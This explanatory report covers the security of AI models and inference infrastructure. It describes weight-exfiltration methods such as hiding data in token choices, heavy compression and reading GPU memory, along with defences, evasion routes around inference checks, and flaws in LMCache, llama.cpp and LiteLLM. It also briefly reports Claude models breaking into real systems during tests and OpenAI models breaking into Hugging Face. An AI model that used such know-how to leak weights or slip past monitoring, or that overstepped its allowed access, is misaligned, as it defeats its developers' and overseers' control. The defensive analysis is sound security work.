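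Suppliers can be a weak point even when nobody accesses the weights. In an April 2026 incident, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data collection platform and got an API key, a code that lets a program use a model. For roughly two weeks, the key gave access to several models, including Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not released to the public. Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning about it and found that nobody had accessed the weights or customer data. Because the contractors could use the models but not copy them, they lost access once Anthropic responded.

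### What the redactions hide

In February Anthropic removed some of its text about the second approver and redacted the entire appendix before the one on weight security, citing public safety for both changes. In August it redacted caveats on six of the ten controls without saying which, according to ai.rud.is. The controls may have gotten worse, or Anthropic may have documented more of their limits or become more careful about publishing them.

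Outsiders therefore know which controls exist, but not how much they cover. They can't tell whether anyone can skip the second approval in an emergency, whether the egress limits apply at every cloud that runs Claude, or how fast data can leave under those limits. These details matter because a thief who found one connection without an egress limit would hardly be slowed by the limits on the others.

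Anthropic has good reason to hide such gaps, since a list of them would help attackers. A trusted outside reviewer could read the full text and report whether the controls are good enough without revealing the details. Since April 2026, Anthropic's policy has allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, to request an outside review of a risk report. The trust did not request one for the August report, as thezvi noted in the blog commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*.

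Anthropic shares the unredacted version of its security roadmap with all its full-time employees. It keeps some details of its protections out of the public version so that attackers can't use them, but a disloyal employee can read them.

### What is known about OpenAI and Google DeepMind

In 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI blocks unapproved internet connections, which limits where data can go. Anthropic's egress limits instead restrict how fast data can leave. A thief might get around OpenAI's block by using an approved connection, and around Anthropic's limits by sending data slowly. The two measures work well together, because a thief facing both would have to find an approved connection and send the data through it slowly.

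Unlike OpenAI's fingerprint locks, none of Anthropic's ten controls concerns the security of buildings, although Anthropic does plan for physical attacks. Its 2024 plans included searches for hidden listening devices and staged break-ins by its own testers.

The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommends a level on RAND's scale for each dangerous capability it covers. These levels are easier to compare with RAND's work than Anthropic's ASL-3 is, but they are goals. They show how strong an attacker Google DeepMind thinks it should plan for, without describing the controls in place or establishing whether those controls would stop such an attacker.

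### The plan for isolated environments

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, a public list of goals that the company updates, shows how its view of isolated networks changed during 2026.

In early April Anthropic started two "moonshot" research projects on defences against the most capable attackers. One was a trial version of a highly secure research environment. The other was inference verification, which checks that a server's outputs came from the stated weights. On 5 May Anthropic postponed the deadline for the first phase from 15 May to 30 September to put more effort into ordinary security improvements. It also reported that early discussions had left it sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, by which time it thought powerful AI might arrive.

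Anthropic was more positive on 19 October. It had built a prototype of its main workflows and infrastructure under extreme security, and had run workloads in it to find out how much productivity it would lose. It had also examined the systems that would take longest to change, listed the controls it would need, and begun to put them into production. It had not focused on physical security to the same extent. Anthropic plans to run inference in isolated environments "in the near future", but it gave no date and did not publish how much productivity it would lose. That figure would help show whether its doubts in May were justified.

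The October plan may be consistent with those doubts, because isolating inference is a smaller job than isolating a whole company, whose researchers constantly need outside code and data. An inference server needs only a few connections, but it can't be completely isolated if it answers customers. Anthropic has not said whether the isolated servers will handle customers' questions or only its own staff's. If they serve customers, their security will depend on how well Anthropic controls the remaining connection.

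A simple mistake can also break isolation. In July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. The models had reached the internet because another company's test environment was misconfigured, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). thezvi wrote that Anthropic noticed the incidents only when it reviewed old tests. Companies that rely on isolated networks need to keep checking that the isolation works.

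Anthropic's security goals are not hard commitments, as GovAI pointed out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, so the company can miss or change them without breaking a promise. Anthropic has said, though, that falling short would reflect poorly on it. The schedule is also tight. In the roadmap, Anthropic considers it plausible that its models could automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027, and it recommends SL4 for the whole industry once models can do this. Its target for completing "a strong majority" of its ordinary security improvements is 1 July 2027.

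## Slowing and detecting theft of weights from an inference server

An attacker who has taken over an inference server can read the weights but still has to get them out of the data centre. Suppose the weights take up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits, and the attacker has a hidden channel that carries 1 megabit per second. Sending them takes 16 million seconds, or about 185 days. Compressing them to a sixteenth of their size first cuts this to under 12 days. A security team has a good chance of noticing an intruder within six months, but a much smaller chance within a fortnight.

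In May 2025, Anthropic said it expected to lower its egress limits over time until even a thief who had broken deep into its systems would find it very difficult to steal the weights before someone noticed. Setting the limits also forced the company to learn what data was leaving its systems, which made intruders easier to detect.

### Why a cap on output is not enough

A cap on outbound data has to be high enough for the service's own answers. A service that produces a trillion tokens a day, at about 4 bytes each, sends out 4 terabytes of text. A cap that allows this much data is high enough for two copies of the 2-terabyte model every day, so an attacker who can disguise the weights as answers can steal the model without exceeding the cap.

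The owner can lower the cap by compressing the answers. *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, a 2024 proposal from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, describes a way to do this with two data centres. The strong model runs only in the inner one, behind a strict cap. A weaker model, trained to imitate the strong one and less worrying if stolen, runs in both. The weaker model predicts each token of the answer, the inner data centre sends only the information needed to correct the predictions, and the outer one rebuilds the full text.

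In a small experiment for the proposal, answers took up less than 1 bit per token. At 1 bit per token, the trillion tokens take up 125 gigabytes instead of 4 terabytes. An attacker who could use all of that capacity would need 16 days to send the full weights, or one day to send a copy compressed sixteenfold. Redwood Research hoped to reach 0.1 bits per token, which would raise the time for the compressed copy to ten days, but its experiment suggested that this would require further measures.

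Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the proposal, estimated about a 25% chance that upload limits could cheaply rule out every theft except a physical one, and about a 60% chance that they would be a useful line of defence. These estimates partly depend on how much a model writes. Greenblatt thought a lab's best model might generate roughly as many tokens in its lifetime as it has weights. The service in the example would generate that many in a day if its 2 terabytes hold a trillion 2-byte weights.

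Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, tested a much tighter limit, in which the strong model sends out only yes-or-no answers. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, drafts an answer and writes ten yes-or-no questions about the draft. The much stronger Claude Opus 4.5 answers each with one bit, and Haiku revises. If the trillion tokens a day are a billion answers of 1,000 tokens each, Opus would send out 1.25 gigabytes a day. At that rate, stealing the full weights would take more than four years, and stealing the compressed copy would take 100 days.

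For now, this method would give users answers closer in quality to the small model's than to the large one's. On problems that Opus could solve and Haiku could not, it corrected between 7% and 72% of Haiku's answers, depending on the test. But Haiku did nearly as well on several tests when it answered its own questions. On school maths problems it corrected 19% alone and 23% with Opus's help, and on competition maths it did better alone. Opus was also given the correct solutions, which it would not have in a real service. The same team's lossless method is easier to adopt. It shrinks ordinary chat text to about a tenth of its size as a list of tokens, or roughly 200 gigabytes a day in the example.

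### How far a thief can compress the weights

Companies also compress their models, but they need the compressed model to answer quickly. A thief can compress a model much more, because he can use time and computing power to repair it once he has the file. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, replaced small groups of weights with the nearest entries in a list of typical patterns, then unpacked the model and trained it further to repair the damage.

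They tested the results on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions on which guessing scores about 25%:

| Model | Bits per weight | Reduction in size | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 16 (original) | None | 56.5% |
| | 2.03 | 8 times | 55.5% |
| | 1.15 | 14 times | 54.9% |
| | 0.58 | 28 times | 48.4% |
| Qwen2-7B | 16 (original) | None | 70.5% |
| | 3.01 | 5 times | 65.5% |
| | 2.26 | 7 times | 61.2% |
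| | 1.5 | 11 times | 48.5% |

Brown and colleagues describe the small model at 1.15 bits as compressed sixteenfold, although going from 16 bits to 1.15 is a reduction of nearly fourteenfold. It lost only 1.6 points on MMLU, but that exam doesn't measure some of the damage. The repaired model was about 1.5 times as uncertain when predicting the next token of ordinary web text.

The larger model lost far more, but it also got far less further training to repair the damage (50 million tokens instead of a billion), so the results don't show whether larger models are harder to compress. Brown and colleagues suspect they are easier to compress. They shrank Llama-3-70B by a factor of 160 while keeping its weights numerically close to the originals, but they did not run the compressed model to see whether it still worked.

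How much damage a thief would accept depends on what he wants. A competitor who plans to study the model or train it further could accept a few lost points, because he has still avoided most of the cost of training. Someone who wants the model for long, difficult tasks might not, and MMLU is a poor measure of performance on those. Compression also helps the thief less if the owner has already compressed the weights. Going from 8 bits per weight to 1.15 makes the file only seven times smaller.

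To estimate the time a theft would take, Brown and colleagues use a simple formula:

T = (M × c) / (E × N × s)

T is the number of days, M the size of the model in bits, and c the fraction of that size left after compression. E is the number of bits the service sends each user per day, N the number of accounts the thief controls, and s the share of each answer he can use for hidden data. Their example is a model like GPT-4 with 1.8 trillion weights and a thief with 200,000 accounts who can use a tenth of what they receive. They assume 32-fold compression, which they call extreme, though they report that their method still preserves some of a model's performance at that level. The formula then gives these times:

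| What each user receives per day | Full weights | Compressed 32 times |
|---|---|---|
| 10 pages of text | 6,000 days | 188 days |
| The same plus one image | 118 days | 4 days |
| The same plus 30 minutes of speech | 6 days | 4 hours |

If the owner has a 0.1% chance of catching the thief each day, compression raises the thief's chance of success in the text-only case from about 0.2% to 83%. Brown and colleagues hold this low detection rate fixed, even though a busier thief would probably be easier to spot.

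Adding a single image helps the thief more than the compression does, because it multiplies the traffic by about 50. Brown and colleagues therefore suggest separating the language model's servers from the systems that produce images and speech. The servers holding the language model's weights then need to send out only text, so the cap on their outgoing traffic can be much lower.

They also tested three defences that change the weights. One used extra training to make the weights less regular and so harder to compress, but it raised the cost to the thief by only 3% to 10%.

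Another defence is to keep rearranging the weights without changing the model's answers, so that pieces stolen on different days don't fit together. Brown and colleagues found a way to undo the rearrangement with little compute for one layer of a small model, but recovering a whole model this way seemed much harder. The defence may therefore still slow a thief down.

They preferred a hidden watermark that records when and where a copy was in use. Adding it to a layer took a tenth of a second, and they could still read it without errors after further training. It could help the owner recognise a stolen model and find the server it came from, but it can't prevent a theft. They did not test whether a thief could remove it deliberately, and heavy compression might damage it.

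### Recomputing answers to find hidden data

A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and the server picks one at random according to those probabilities. When several words would fit, an attacker who controls the server can choose among them to send a message. For example, he and an outside partner could agree that "big" means 0 and "large" means 1. Each choice between the two then sends one bit, and the answer still reads normally. Hiding a message in innocent-looking data is called steganography.

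*Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration* (Karvonen, 2024) proposes using a language model to flag improbable text. This would catch weights sent as long strings of numbers, but would miss an attacker who picks only likely words. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a stricter test, which checks whether each word is the one the server should have drawn.

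They can do this because a computer's random numbers come from a starting value called a seed, and the same seed always produces the same numbers. If the seed should have led to "big" but the answer contains "large", something has gone wrong.

Rinberg and colleagues assume a strong attacker. He controls the inference server completely and can rewrite any answer before it leaves. His partner can send any prompts he likes, and may know the seeds and the probability of every word. The check works as follows:

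1. A trusted system records every prompt and answer, together with the seed and the version of the model.
2. A separate verification server picks some of these records at random and runs a trusted copy of the model on them. It already has the full answer, so it can check all the tokens at once, which takes much less computing time than writing them one by one.
3. For each token, it estimates how likely an honest server would have been to draw that token with that seed.
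4. It marks unlikely tokens as suspicious. If a token was also outside the model's own top few choices, it marks the token as dangerous.

Step 3 needs an estimate because an honest server doesn't always produce the same output. GPUs add up long lists of numbers in an order that can depend on how many requests they are handling, and rounding makes the totals differ slightly. If two tokens are almost tied, either may be picked. vLLM, for example, adds a random number to each token's score and picks the token with the highest total. The verification server recreates those random numbers and estimates how easily a small error could have changed which token was picked. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, developed this scoring method in parallel for the broader purpose of letting providers and their customers check for errors or tampering.

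Near-ties between tokens let the attacker hide a small amount of data in an answer. If the verification server would accept k different tokens at one position, his choice among them can carry at most log₂ k bits, which is zero for one acceptable token and one bit for two. Adding up these limits across all positions gives the most he could hide in the whole answer.

In the experiments, about 2% of tokens were near-ties. A 500-token answer would have about ten, which could hide about 10 bits if each had two possible winners. Without any checks, the attacker could replace every token with any other in the model's vocabulary, so each token would carry about 16 bits and the whole answer about 8,000.

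### How much the check slows a thief

Rinberg and colleagues tested four open-weight models with between 3 billion and 30 billion parameters, generating up to 500 tokens for each of 500 prompts from real conversations. They calculated the most data any attacker could have hidden in the output without sending a token marked as dangerous, but did not stage a theft. For the largest model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, this was less than 0.5% of what an attacker could send if the output were not checked, so a theft would take at least 200 times as long. In their example, stealing a 1-terabyte model from a service that sends out a terabyte a day would take more than 200 days instead of one.

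That comparison somewhat overstates how much the check helps. The thief who needs only one day fills every answer with raw data, which a simple filter for gibberish would catch. Brown and colleagues put the limit for data hidden in normal text at about 5 bits per word, or nearly 4 per token. The check slows a thief who already has to work within that limit by a factor closer to 50. However, the 0.5% is an upper limit, and a real attacker would probably manage less.

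For the service with a trillion tokens a day, 0.5% of 16 bits per token is 10 gigabytes a day, or slightly less than 1 megabit per second, about the rate of the hidden channel in the opening example. At that rate, copying out the full weights would take 200 days, but a copy compressed sixteenfold would take only about 12, so compression can cancel much of the delay the check adds.

But those figures assume that the thief's partner receives every answer the service sends. If he has only 0.2% of the users, the share Brown and colleagues thought a thief could reach without easily being noticed, stealing even the compressed copy would take about 17 years. Checking customers' identities and limiting fake accounts could therefore help as much as a better detector.

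Busy servers may leave more room for hidden data than the test machines did. Rinberg and colleagues sent the same prompt to OpenAI's 4o-mini 1,000 times with the same seed, and the answers diverged at about 5% of the points compared. The figure was 0.2% for a Llama model on their own equipment. A large service might have to make its servers more consistent to get the protection measured in the experiments.

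False alarms are another practical problem. The paper gives their rate as less than 1% of tokens in the abstract but 0.01% in the introduction. At 0.01%, about one in 20 honest 500-token answers would contain a false alarm, while at 1%, each would contain five on average. At either rate, a single flagged token is poor evidence of theft, so the security team has to look for accounts or machines with unusually many flagged tokens. Rinberg and colleagues leave the exact rule to each company because nobody knows in advance how an attacker will spread out the data.

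The verification server can check a random sample of answers instead of all of them. If 1% of answers contain hidden data, a random sample of 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one of them, however many answers the service sends. A sample of 12,460 has the same chance of including at least 100 of them, which makes a pattern much easier to see.

### What the check assumes

Rinberg and colleagues say that their method can't protect the weights by itself. It covers only data hidden in the text of answers, and its guarantee depends on several assumptions:

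- The attacker has no side channel. Otherwise he could send data through the timing of an answer, for example by delaying certain tokens, without changing a word.
- Nobody carries the weights out on a disk or copies them from a backup or a developer's machine.
- The verification server is secure. It needs its own copy of the weights, which makes it another target, but it has to send out only its verdicts and can have a very low egress limit.
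- The records are complete, and nobody can change them later. No answer may leave without a matching prompt.
- The attacker can't predict which answers the verification server will check.
- The attacker can't influence the seeds. If he could, he might try one after another until an honest answer happened to contain his message.

The experiments also left out speculative decoding, a common way to speed up inference in which a small model proposes tokens and the large model accepts or rejects them. Some versions accept any proposed token that is likely enough, which would give an attacker more choices.

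The check also wouldn't catch a model that had learned during training to reveal its own weights, because the trusted copy would produce the same answers. It doesn't stop an intruder from using the model on the server, either. Greenblatt considered that less bad than losing the weights, but still a potentially huge problem.

When the check finds something, the company can slow down the accounts involved, isolate a machine, or hold back answers until they pass the check. Holding back answers could stop a leak as it happens, but customers would have to wait.

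### Anthropic's prototype

Anthropic reported on 19 October 2026 that it had built a prototype, running on its production service, to check that outputs come from a particular set of weights. While building it, the company also began digitally signing all tokens that pass between its internal systems. The signatures have caught one extremely rare fault, which turned out to be harmless.

A signature shows that nobody has changed a token since it was signed. An attacker who controls the inference server may be able to alter the answer before signing and have the server sign the altered version. Recomputing the answer can reveal that change, which the signature would miss.

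Anthropic renamed the project from "provable inference" to "inference verification" because it saw several ways to make sure nobody had tampered with the tokens. A strict mathematical proof would be far too slow for a public service. Rinberg and colleagues cite methods that take hundreds to thousands of seconds per token for models the size of Llama 2.

The prototype shows that this kind of check can run on a large commercial service, which the experiments on small models could not show. But Anthropic gave no figures for how much traffic the prototype checks, how many false alarms it raises, or how much hidden data could still get through. Anthropic also did not say whether a failed check blocks the answer.

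### Scrambling the weights in GPU memory

A thief who can read a GPU's memory from outside the inference server can steal the weights without hiding them in the model's answers. *CLOAKLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) considers a company running its model on rented machines in a shared data centre. The attacker might control a neighbouring machine or another GPU on the same high-speed network, or might attach a probe to the hardware. The company's egress limit may not stop the theft, because the attacker can send the data out through a different machine.

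Such an attacker gets the raw contents of memory without the records that show which part belongs where. The attacker can usually do without these records, because inference software stores weights in long, continuous blocks and loads the layers in order. CloakLM removes these clues by loading the layers in random order and scattering the weights across memory in 2-megabyte pages. The inference software keeps a map of the pages so that it can still use the weights. CloakLM also fills the spare capacity of the link between the GPU and the rest of the machine with meaningless traffic. This raised the time needed to copy 48 gigabytes from 45 seconds to more than 8 minutes, which is still very short.

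Most of CloakLM's protection comes from scattering data across physical memory. Jain and colleagues found that it reduced the share of the address ranges they measured that were in continuous stretches of physical memory from over 90% to below 3%. They then tried to rebuild models from copies of the memory, assuming that the attacker knew the model's design and had one correct answer to test attempts against. They rebuilt 11 gigabytes of a model in about eight hours without CloakLM, but could not rebuild even 64 megabytes in the same time with it.

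The protection adds little overhead. Jain and colleagues measured no slowdown in answering requests when they rearranged the memory only about once every 1,500 inference steps. Starting the service took about 1.1 seconds longer per gigabyte of weights, mostly because of the extra traffic.

The test shows that simple trial and error no longer works. Even 64 megabytes makes 32 pages, which can be arranged in more than 10³⁵ orders. But the weights are still readable, and a cleverer attacker might find patterns in the numbers that show which pages belong together. An attacker who controls the serving machine's operating system doesn't need to guess, because he can read the map. Jain and colleagues call their goal "cost imposition, not secrecy", and they designed CloakLM to work alongside hardware protections that try to keep outsiders from reading the memory.

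## Flaws in inference software and servers left open to the internet

Much of the world's inference software runs open-weight models, so an intruder usually finds no secret weights to steal. The intruder can still steal users' conversations and the keys stored on the server, use its computing power, and control the answers that users receive.

In the second half of 2026, security researchers reported known types of security flaws in four programs that many of these servers depend on: LMCache, llama.cpp, LiteLLM and an NVIDIA monitoring tool.

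### LMCache: reusing work between requests

As a model processes a prompt, it computes intermediate results for each token and keeps them in memory, in the KV cache, while it generates the answer. If the next request begins with the same long document, the server can reuse these results to save time. LMCache stores the KV cache for vLLM servers and can share it among several machines.

On 7 October 2026 the vulnerability database vuln.today listed a critical flaw in how LMCache machines exchange messages. LMCache unpacked some incoming data with pickle, Python's own format for saving objects. Pickled data can contain instructions that Python carries out while loading it, so a program should never unpickle data from an untrusted source. An intruder who could reach LMCache over the network could run any code with LMCache's permissions, which in the official packages include full control of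 its container. The flaw affects only operators who have opened LMCache to other machines, and a patch is available.

The database lists four more LMCache flaws from the same day and marks none of them as patched. In each case, LMCache allowed the use of its control functions without a password, and two sets of these functions are open to the whole network by default. An outsider who reached them could read the keys in the server's settings, disconnect machines, or run code. The outsider could also shrink other customers' storage quotas so that LMCache discarded their cached results. Those customers would still get their answers, but the server would have to redo the work. vuln.today reports no confirmed attacks using any of the five flaws and gives no count of exposed LMCache servers.

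Programmers had plenty of warning about pickle. *Researchers Find Serious AI Bugs Exposing Meta, Nvidia, and Microsoft Inference Frameworks* (The Hacker News, 2025) reports that the security firm Oligo traced one mistake in using it from Meta's Llama software, where Meta fixed it in October 2024, to other inference programs, including vLLM and programs from NVIDIA and Microsoft. In at least a few cases, programmers had copied the code from one project to the next, and Meta's fix did not correct those copies. More than a year after that fix, Microsoft's Sarathi-Serve was still unpatched and SGLang had only incomplete fixes.

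A minor LMCache flaw from June shows how a cache can also change a model's answers. LMCache identified images by a number with only 65,536 possible values. If two images got the same number, the server could reuse the results for the wrong one, and the model would answer about a picture the user had not sent. With about 300 different images in the cache, the chance that at least two share a number is about 50%. vuln.today lists a patch and rates the flaw's severity at 1.1 out of 10, partly because an attacker needs access to the machine.

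### llama.cpp: borrowing another machine's chips

llama.cpp is an open-source program that runs models on anything from a laptop to a large server. An optional component, the RPC server, lets one machine use the chips of another, so that a team can run a model too large for any single machine it owns. llama.cpp divides the weights and the KV cache among the machines.

On 26 November the security firm VulnCheck disclosed an out-of-bounds write in this component, a flaw that can make it write data outside the memory set aside for it. Faisal (2026), in *Critical llama.cpp Flaw Lets Attackers Run Code on AI Servers*, reports a severity of 9.8 out of 10. The component requires no password, so an intruder could crash the server or run code on it without one. The developers had released a fix two days earlier, and nobody had reported an attack.

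This was the third critical flaw in the component in about five weeks. The developers of llama.cpp call the component "fragile and insecure" and tell users never to run it on an open network. By default it accepts connections only from its own machine, but a team that uses it to combine several machines must open it to at least a private network. Faisal points out that these networks are often larger than their operators realise. An intruder on any machine in such a network could reach the component.

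Few people use the RPC server, and no good count exists of how many copies are exposed. *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (2025) found 4,234 llama.cpp servers and 6,077 vLLM servers on the public internet in April 2025, but its llama.cpp figure covers the main program, not the RPC server. The flaw does not affect someone who runs llama.cpp on one machine and has never started the RPC server.

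That user still needed other updates. A second flaw disclosed in November let anyone who could send requests to llama.cpp's main server freeze it and use up its memory. In August, researchers had presented ten more flaws in llama.cpp at the hacking conference DEF CON, according to Underhill (2026), in *DEF CON 34*. Many were memory errors, which are common in C and C++ programs, where the programmer must check that data fits in the space provided.

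### LiteLLM: one program with all the keys

A company that uses models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic needs an API key from each provider. Many companies store these keys in LiteLLM, an open-source gateway that forwards employees' requests to the right provider, tracks the cost, and controls who may use which model. The company runs this gateway itself, and requests pass through it before they reach the providers' own gateways.

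On 13 October the security firm Check Point described two flaws that even LiteLLM users with the fewest permissions could exploit. The first was a missing permission check, which gave ordinary users access to administrators' functions. With these, a user could read files, lock out the real administrators, and run code on the server, according to ITPro's *LiteLLM flaws allow full admin control and API-key theft*. The second was a server-side request forgery flaw, which lets an attacker choose where a server sends requests. LiteLLM attached the API keys of the company running it to these requests, so the attacker would receive the keys.

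TechRadar's *Security flaws found in top open source AI gateway* lists the second flaw's severity as only 5.3, compared with 8.7 for the first. The lower score may understate the possible cost to the company, because a thief with a provider's key can start running up bills immediately.

LiteLLM fixed both flaws in version 1.83.9. Cybersecurity Help's *SB2026040799* (2026) listed the first on 7 April, with a patch available. A company still vulnerable to it when Check Point published its findings in October had gone six months without the update.

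News reports give very different download figures for LiteLLM. ITPro reports 97 million downloads a month, while Infosecurity Magazine reports almost 100,000. The larger figure is probably right, since TechRadar also reports more than 90 million. The number of companies using LiteLLM is much smaller than the number of downloads, because automated systems often download a program again each time they build an application.

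A scan by the cloud security firm Wiz found 3,074 LiteLLM gateways exposed to the internet, 294 of which accepted an example administrator key, according to The Hacker News' *Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways* (2026). Software updates don't fix this if the company never changes the key. Anyone who knew the key could get the company's provider keys, and in Wiz's tests it also opened a way into cloud accounts.

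Attackers were already exploiting other weaknesses in LiteLLM. In June the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency confirmed attacks using a flaw that let any user run commands on the gateway. It was the second publicly known LiteLLM flaw that attackers had used in a month, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)* (2026). In March a group called TeamPCP had published malicious versions of LiteLLM on the public site where programmers get Python software. Keeping LiteLLM up to date would not have protected a company that installed one of those versions.

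Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM* showed that an attacker who controls the gateway can read every prompt and change the model's answers before they reach the user. Training a model to be honest or to refuse dangerous requests can't prevent this tampering, because it happens after the model has answered. Altered answers are especially dangerous when the user is an AI agent that acts on them, for example by running commands on a programmer's computer.

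Bifrost, a gateway that competes with LiteLLM, has had a similar problem. The Hacker News' *Critical Bifrost AI Gateway Flaw Lets Attackers Run Commands Without Credentials* (2026) describes a flaw that let outsiders run commands if the operator had turned off the password for Bifrost's management functions. Bifrost's developers have fixed it.

### NVIDIA's monitoring tool

NVIDIA's DCGM Exporter reports the temperature, memory use, power consumption and errors of the GPUs in a server, so the operator can spot problems. In four scans between March and May 2026, researchers at the security firm Lava found more than 2,000 servers where anyone on the internet could read these reports. The servers belonged to nearly 300 organisations and had over 12,000 GPUs, worth an estimated $100 million. None of the servers required a password, according to Help Net Security's *High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability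 lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring*.

An attacker can learn from these readings what hardware a server has and how busy it is, though the readings don't include prompts or weights. Many operators had also exposed a second monitoring tool, Node Exporter, which in some cases showed the exact versions of a server's software. An attacker can look up those versions in a public list of known flaws.

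About a quarter of the servers with DCGM Exporter also exposed its debugging functions. Enough simultaneous requests to these functions could use up the tool's memory and crash it, leaving the operator unable to see whether the GPUs were working properly. The extra load could also slow down a model on the same machine. Lava's researchers first assumed that the operators had misconfigured the tool, but then found the same behaviour in NVIDIA's unmodified official package. NVIDIA published a notice on 28 July, rated the flaw 8.2 out of 10, and fixed it. The debugging functions are now off by default.

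NVIDIA's fix leaves the readings visible, so an operator still has to take the tool off the public internet. It is not always clear whose job that is. Lava found 71 exposed copies on machines rented from the cloud company Voltage Park. Voltage Park said its customers had installed all of them, and its security team contacted those customers.

### How many AI servers are open

A server with no known flaws can still be open to anyone if it doesn't require a password. In September 2026 Mysterium VPN reported 36,769 exposed AI endpoints, which are addresses where a program can send requests to an AI service. *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reports that only 2% of them, or about 735, had a web login in front of them. Mysterium sells a privacy and security product, so it has a commercial interest in publicising such dangers. Some of the other 98% may also have been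 partly protected, because some AI programs respond to an initial request without a login but require a key to run the model.

Researchers usually make such counts with search engines like Shodan, which contact addresses all over the internet and record the replies. Cisco's *Detecting Exposed LLM Servers* explains that each AI program normally uses a particular port, so researchers search for servers with that port open. They then check the text of the replies to exclude other programs that use the same port. This method misses servers on unusual ports and can include honeypots, which are decoys for studying attackers.

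Counts of exposed servers can differ widely even for one program. Ollama, a popular tool for running open-weight models, has no password protection when first installed. The table compares counts from Cisco, SentinelLABS (*Silent Brothers*), LeakIX (*12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed*, 2026) and insecurestack (*EU's exposed AI infrastructure*), along with an estimate from the security firm Cyera, reported in The Hacker News (*Ollama Out-of-Bounds Read Vulnerability Allows Remote Process Memory Leak*, 2026).

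| Who counted | When | What they counted | Ollama servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco | September 2025 | Results of a Shodan search | 1,139 |
| SentinelLABS, with Censys | Repeated scans | Servers reachable from the internet | About 175,000 |
| LeakIX | February 2026 | Servers with no password | About 12,000 |
| insecurestack | April 2026 | Results of the same Shodan search as Cisco's | Over 25,000 |
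| Cyera | May 2026 | Servers that one flaw probably affected | Over 300,000 |

The rise from 1,139 to over 25,000 is the closest these figures come to a trend, because both counts come from the same search. insecurestack thinks part of the increase came from Shodan getting better at recognising Ollama, but doubts that this explains all of it. The other figures measure different things, so comparing them doesn't show growth or decline.

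Cyera's estimate concerned an out-of-bounds read, a flaw that can expose a program's private memory. On an open Ollama server, a stranger could use it to obtain keys, the operator's instructions to the model, and parts of other users' conversations. If a programmer had connected a coding agent to Ollama, the leak could also include files the agent had read. Ollama has fixed the flaw, but LeakIX pointed out that anyone will be able to exploit future flaws on a server without a password, so an operator who only installs updates will be at risk again each time a flaw is found.

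Cybernews researchers found 98 servers running the chat interface OpenWebUI with no password, according to TechRadar's *Multiple OpenWebUI AI servers infected with cryptominers and infostealers*. Attackers had broken into 45 of them and installed programs that mined cryptocurrency or stole passwords. Only 11 were working normally. Some of the infected servers had been online for more than a year.

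Other servers let strangers control what users see. In *We Scanned 1 Million Exposed AI Services* (The Hacker News, 2026), the security firm Intruder found over 90 open installations of tools for building chatbots and agents, in sectors including government and finance. A visitor could have changed the chatbots' instructions, sent users' data elsewhere, or altered the answers. Intruder's explanation is that many of these programs come with password protection turned off. The firm sells security scanning, but anyone can check this claim in the source code.

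### Keeping customers apart on shared servers

AI makes tenant isolation harder because customers often upload their own models. A model saved in the pickle format can contain code, so a host that accepts one may end up running a customer's code on its own machines.

Hosts often run each customer's model in a container, a package of software with its own view of the machine. Containers start faster than virtual machines and use less memory, but containers on the same machine share the core of its operating system, so an attacker who breaks out of one may reach other customers' containers.

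Wiz tested this in 2024 on two companies that host models, Hugging Face and Replicate. Its researchers uploaded a model containing their own code to Hugging Face. When the service ran it, they found weaknesses that could have let them reach other customers' private models. At Replicate, they found a way to interfere with a system that handled many customers' requests, which could have exposed prompts and let an attacker change the answers. Weights were also at risk, because customers upload private models to these services. Both companies fixed the problems. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face.

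In July 2025 Wiz disclosed a flaw in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, which many hosts use to give containers access to GPUs. A malicious container could use the flaw to take over the machine it ran on, including any other customers' data and models there. NVIDIA released a fix, but each host had to install it. A flaw like this can weaken isolation at many competing hosts at once, so a customer can't avoid it just by switching hosts.

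The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) reported in November that attackers had stolen customers' prompts that year from three companies that host AI models. OpenRouter, a service that forwards users' requests to many such companies, dropped the three. It also removed 125 endpoints from the list it offers customers who want a host that keeps none of their data. Deleting prompts can limit what an intruder finds in a host's logs, but it doesn't stop the intruder from copying new prompts as they arrive.

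Isolation can also fail without anyone escaping a container. The LMCache flaw that let outsiders discard customers' cached results was in software the customers shared. A shared cache can also leak information through its response times.

### Stolen accounts and free computing power

Running a large model is expensive, so access to one is worth stealing even when the weights are free. Security researchers call this theft LLMjacking. A thief either finds a server left open to the internet and uses its GPUs, or steals an API key and runs up charges on the victim's account with a provider such as OpenAI.

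A thief with a stolen key can quickly run up a large bill. Bedrock's default limit for Claude is 2 million tokens a minute, or 2.88 billion a day. At an illustrative price of $5 per million tokens, a thief who used the full allowance would cost the victim $14,400 a day, not counting charges for the model's answers. A spending limit would reduce the loss, but a thief who used it up could also cut off the victim's own applications.

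Some thieves resell the access. Pillar Security recorded 35,000 attack sessions on its honeypots between December 2025 and January 2026, an average of 972 a day, according to Techzine's *First large-scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks*. One group searched for exposed AI servers, another tested them, and a website called silver.inc sold access to models from more than 30 providers at 40% to 60% below the normal price. Attempts began within hours of a server appearing in a search engine such as Shodan. The honeypot data doesn't show how many real servers the attackers got into or how much money they made.

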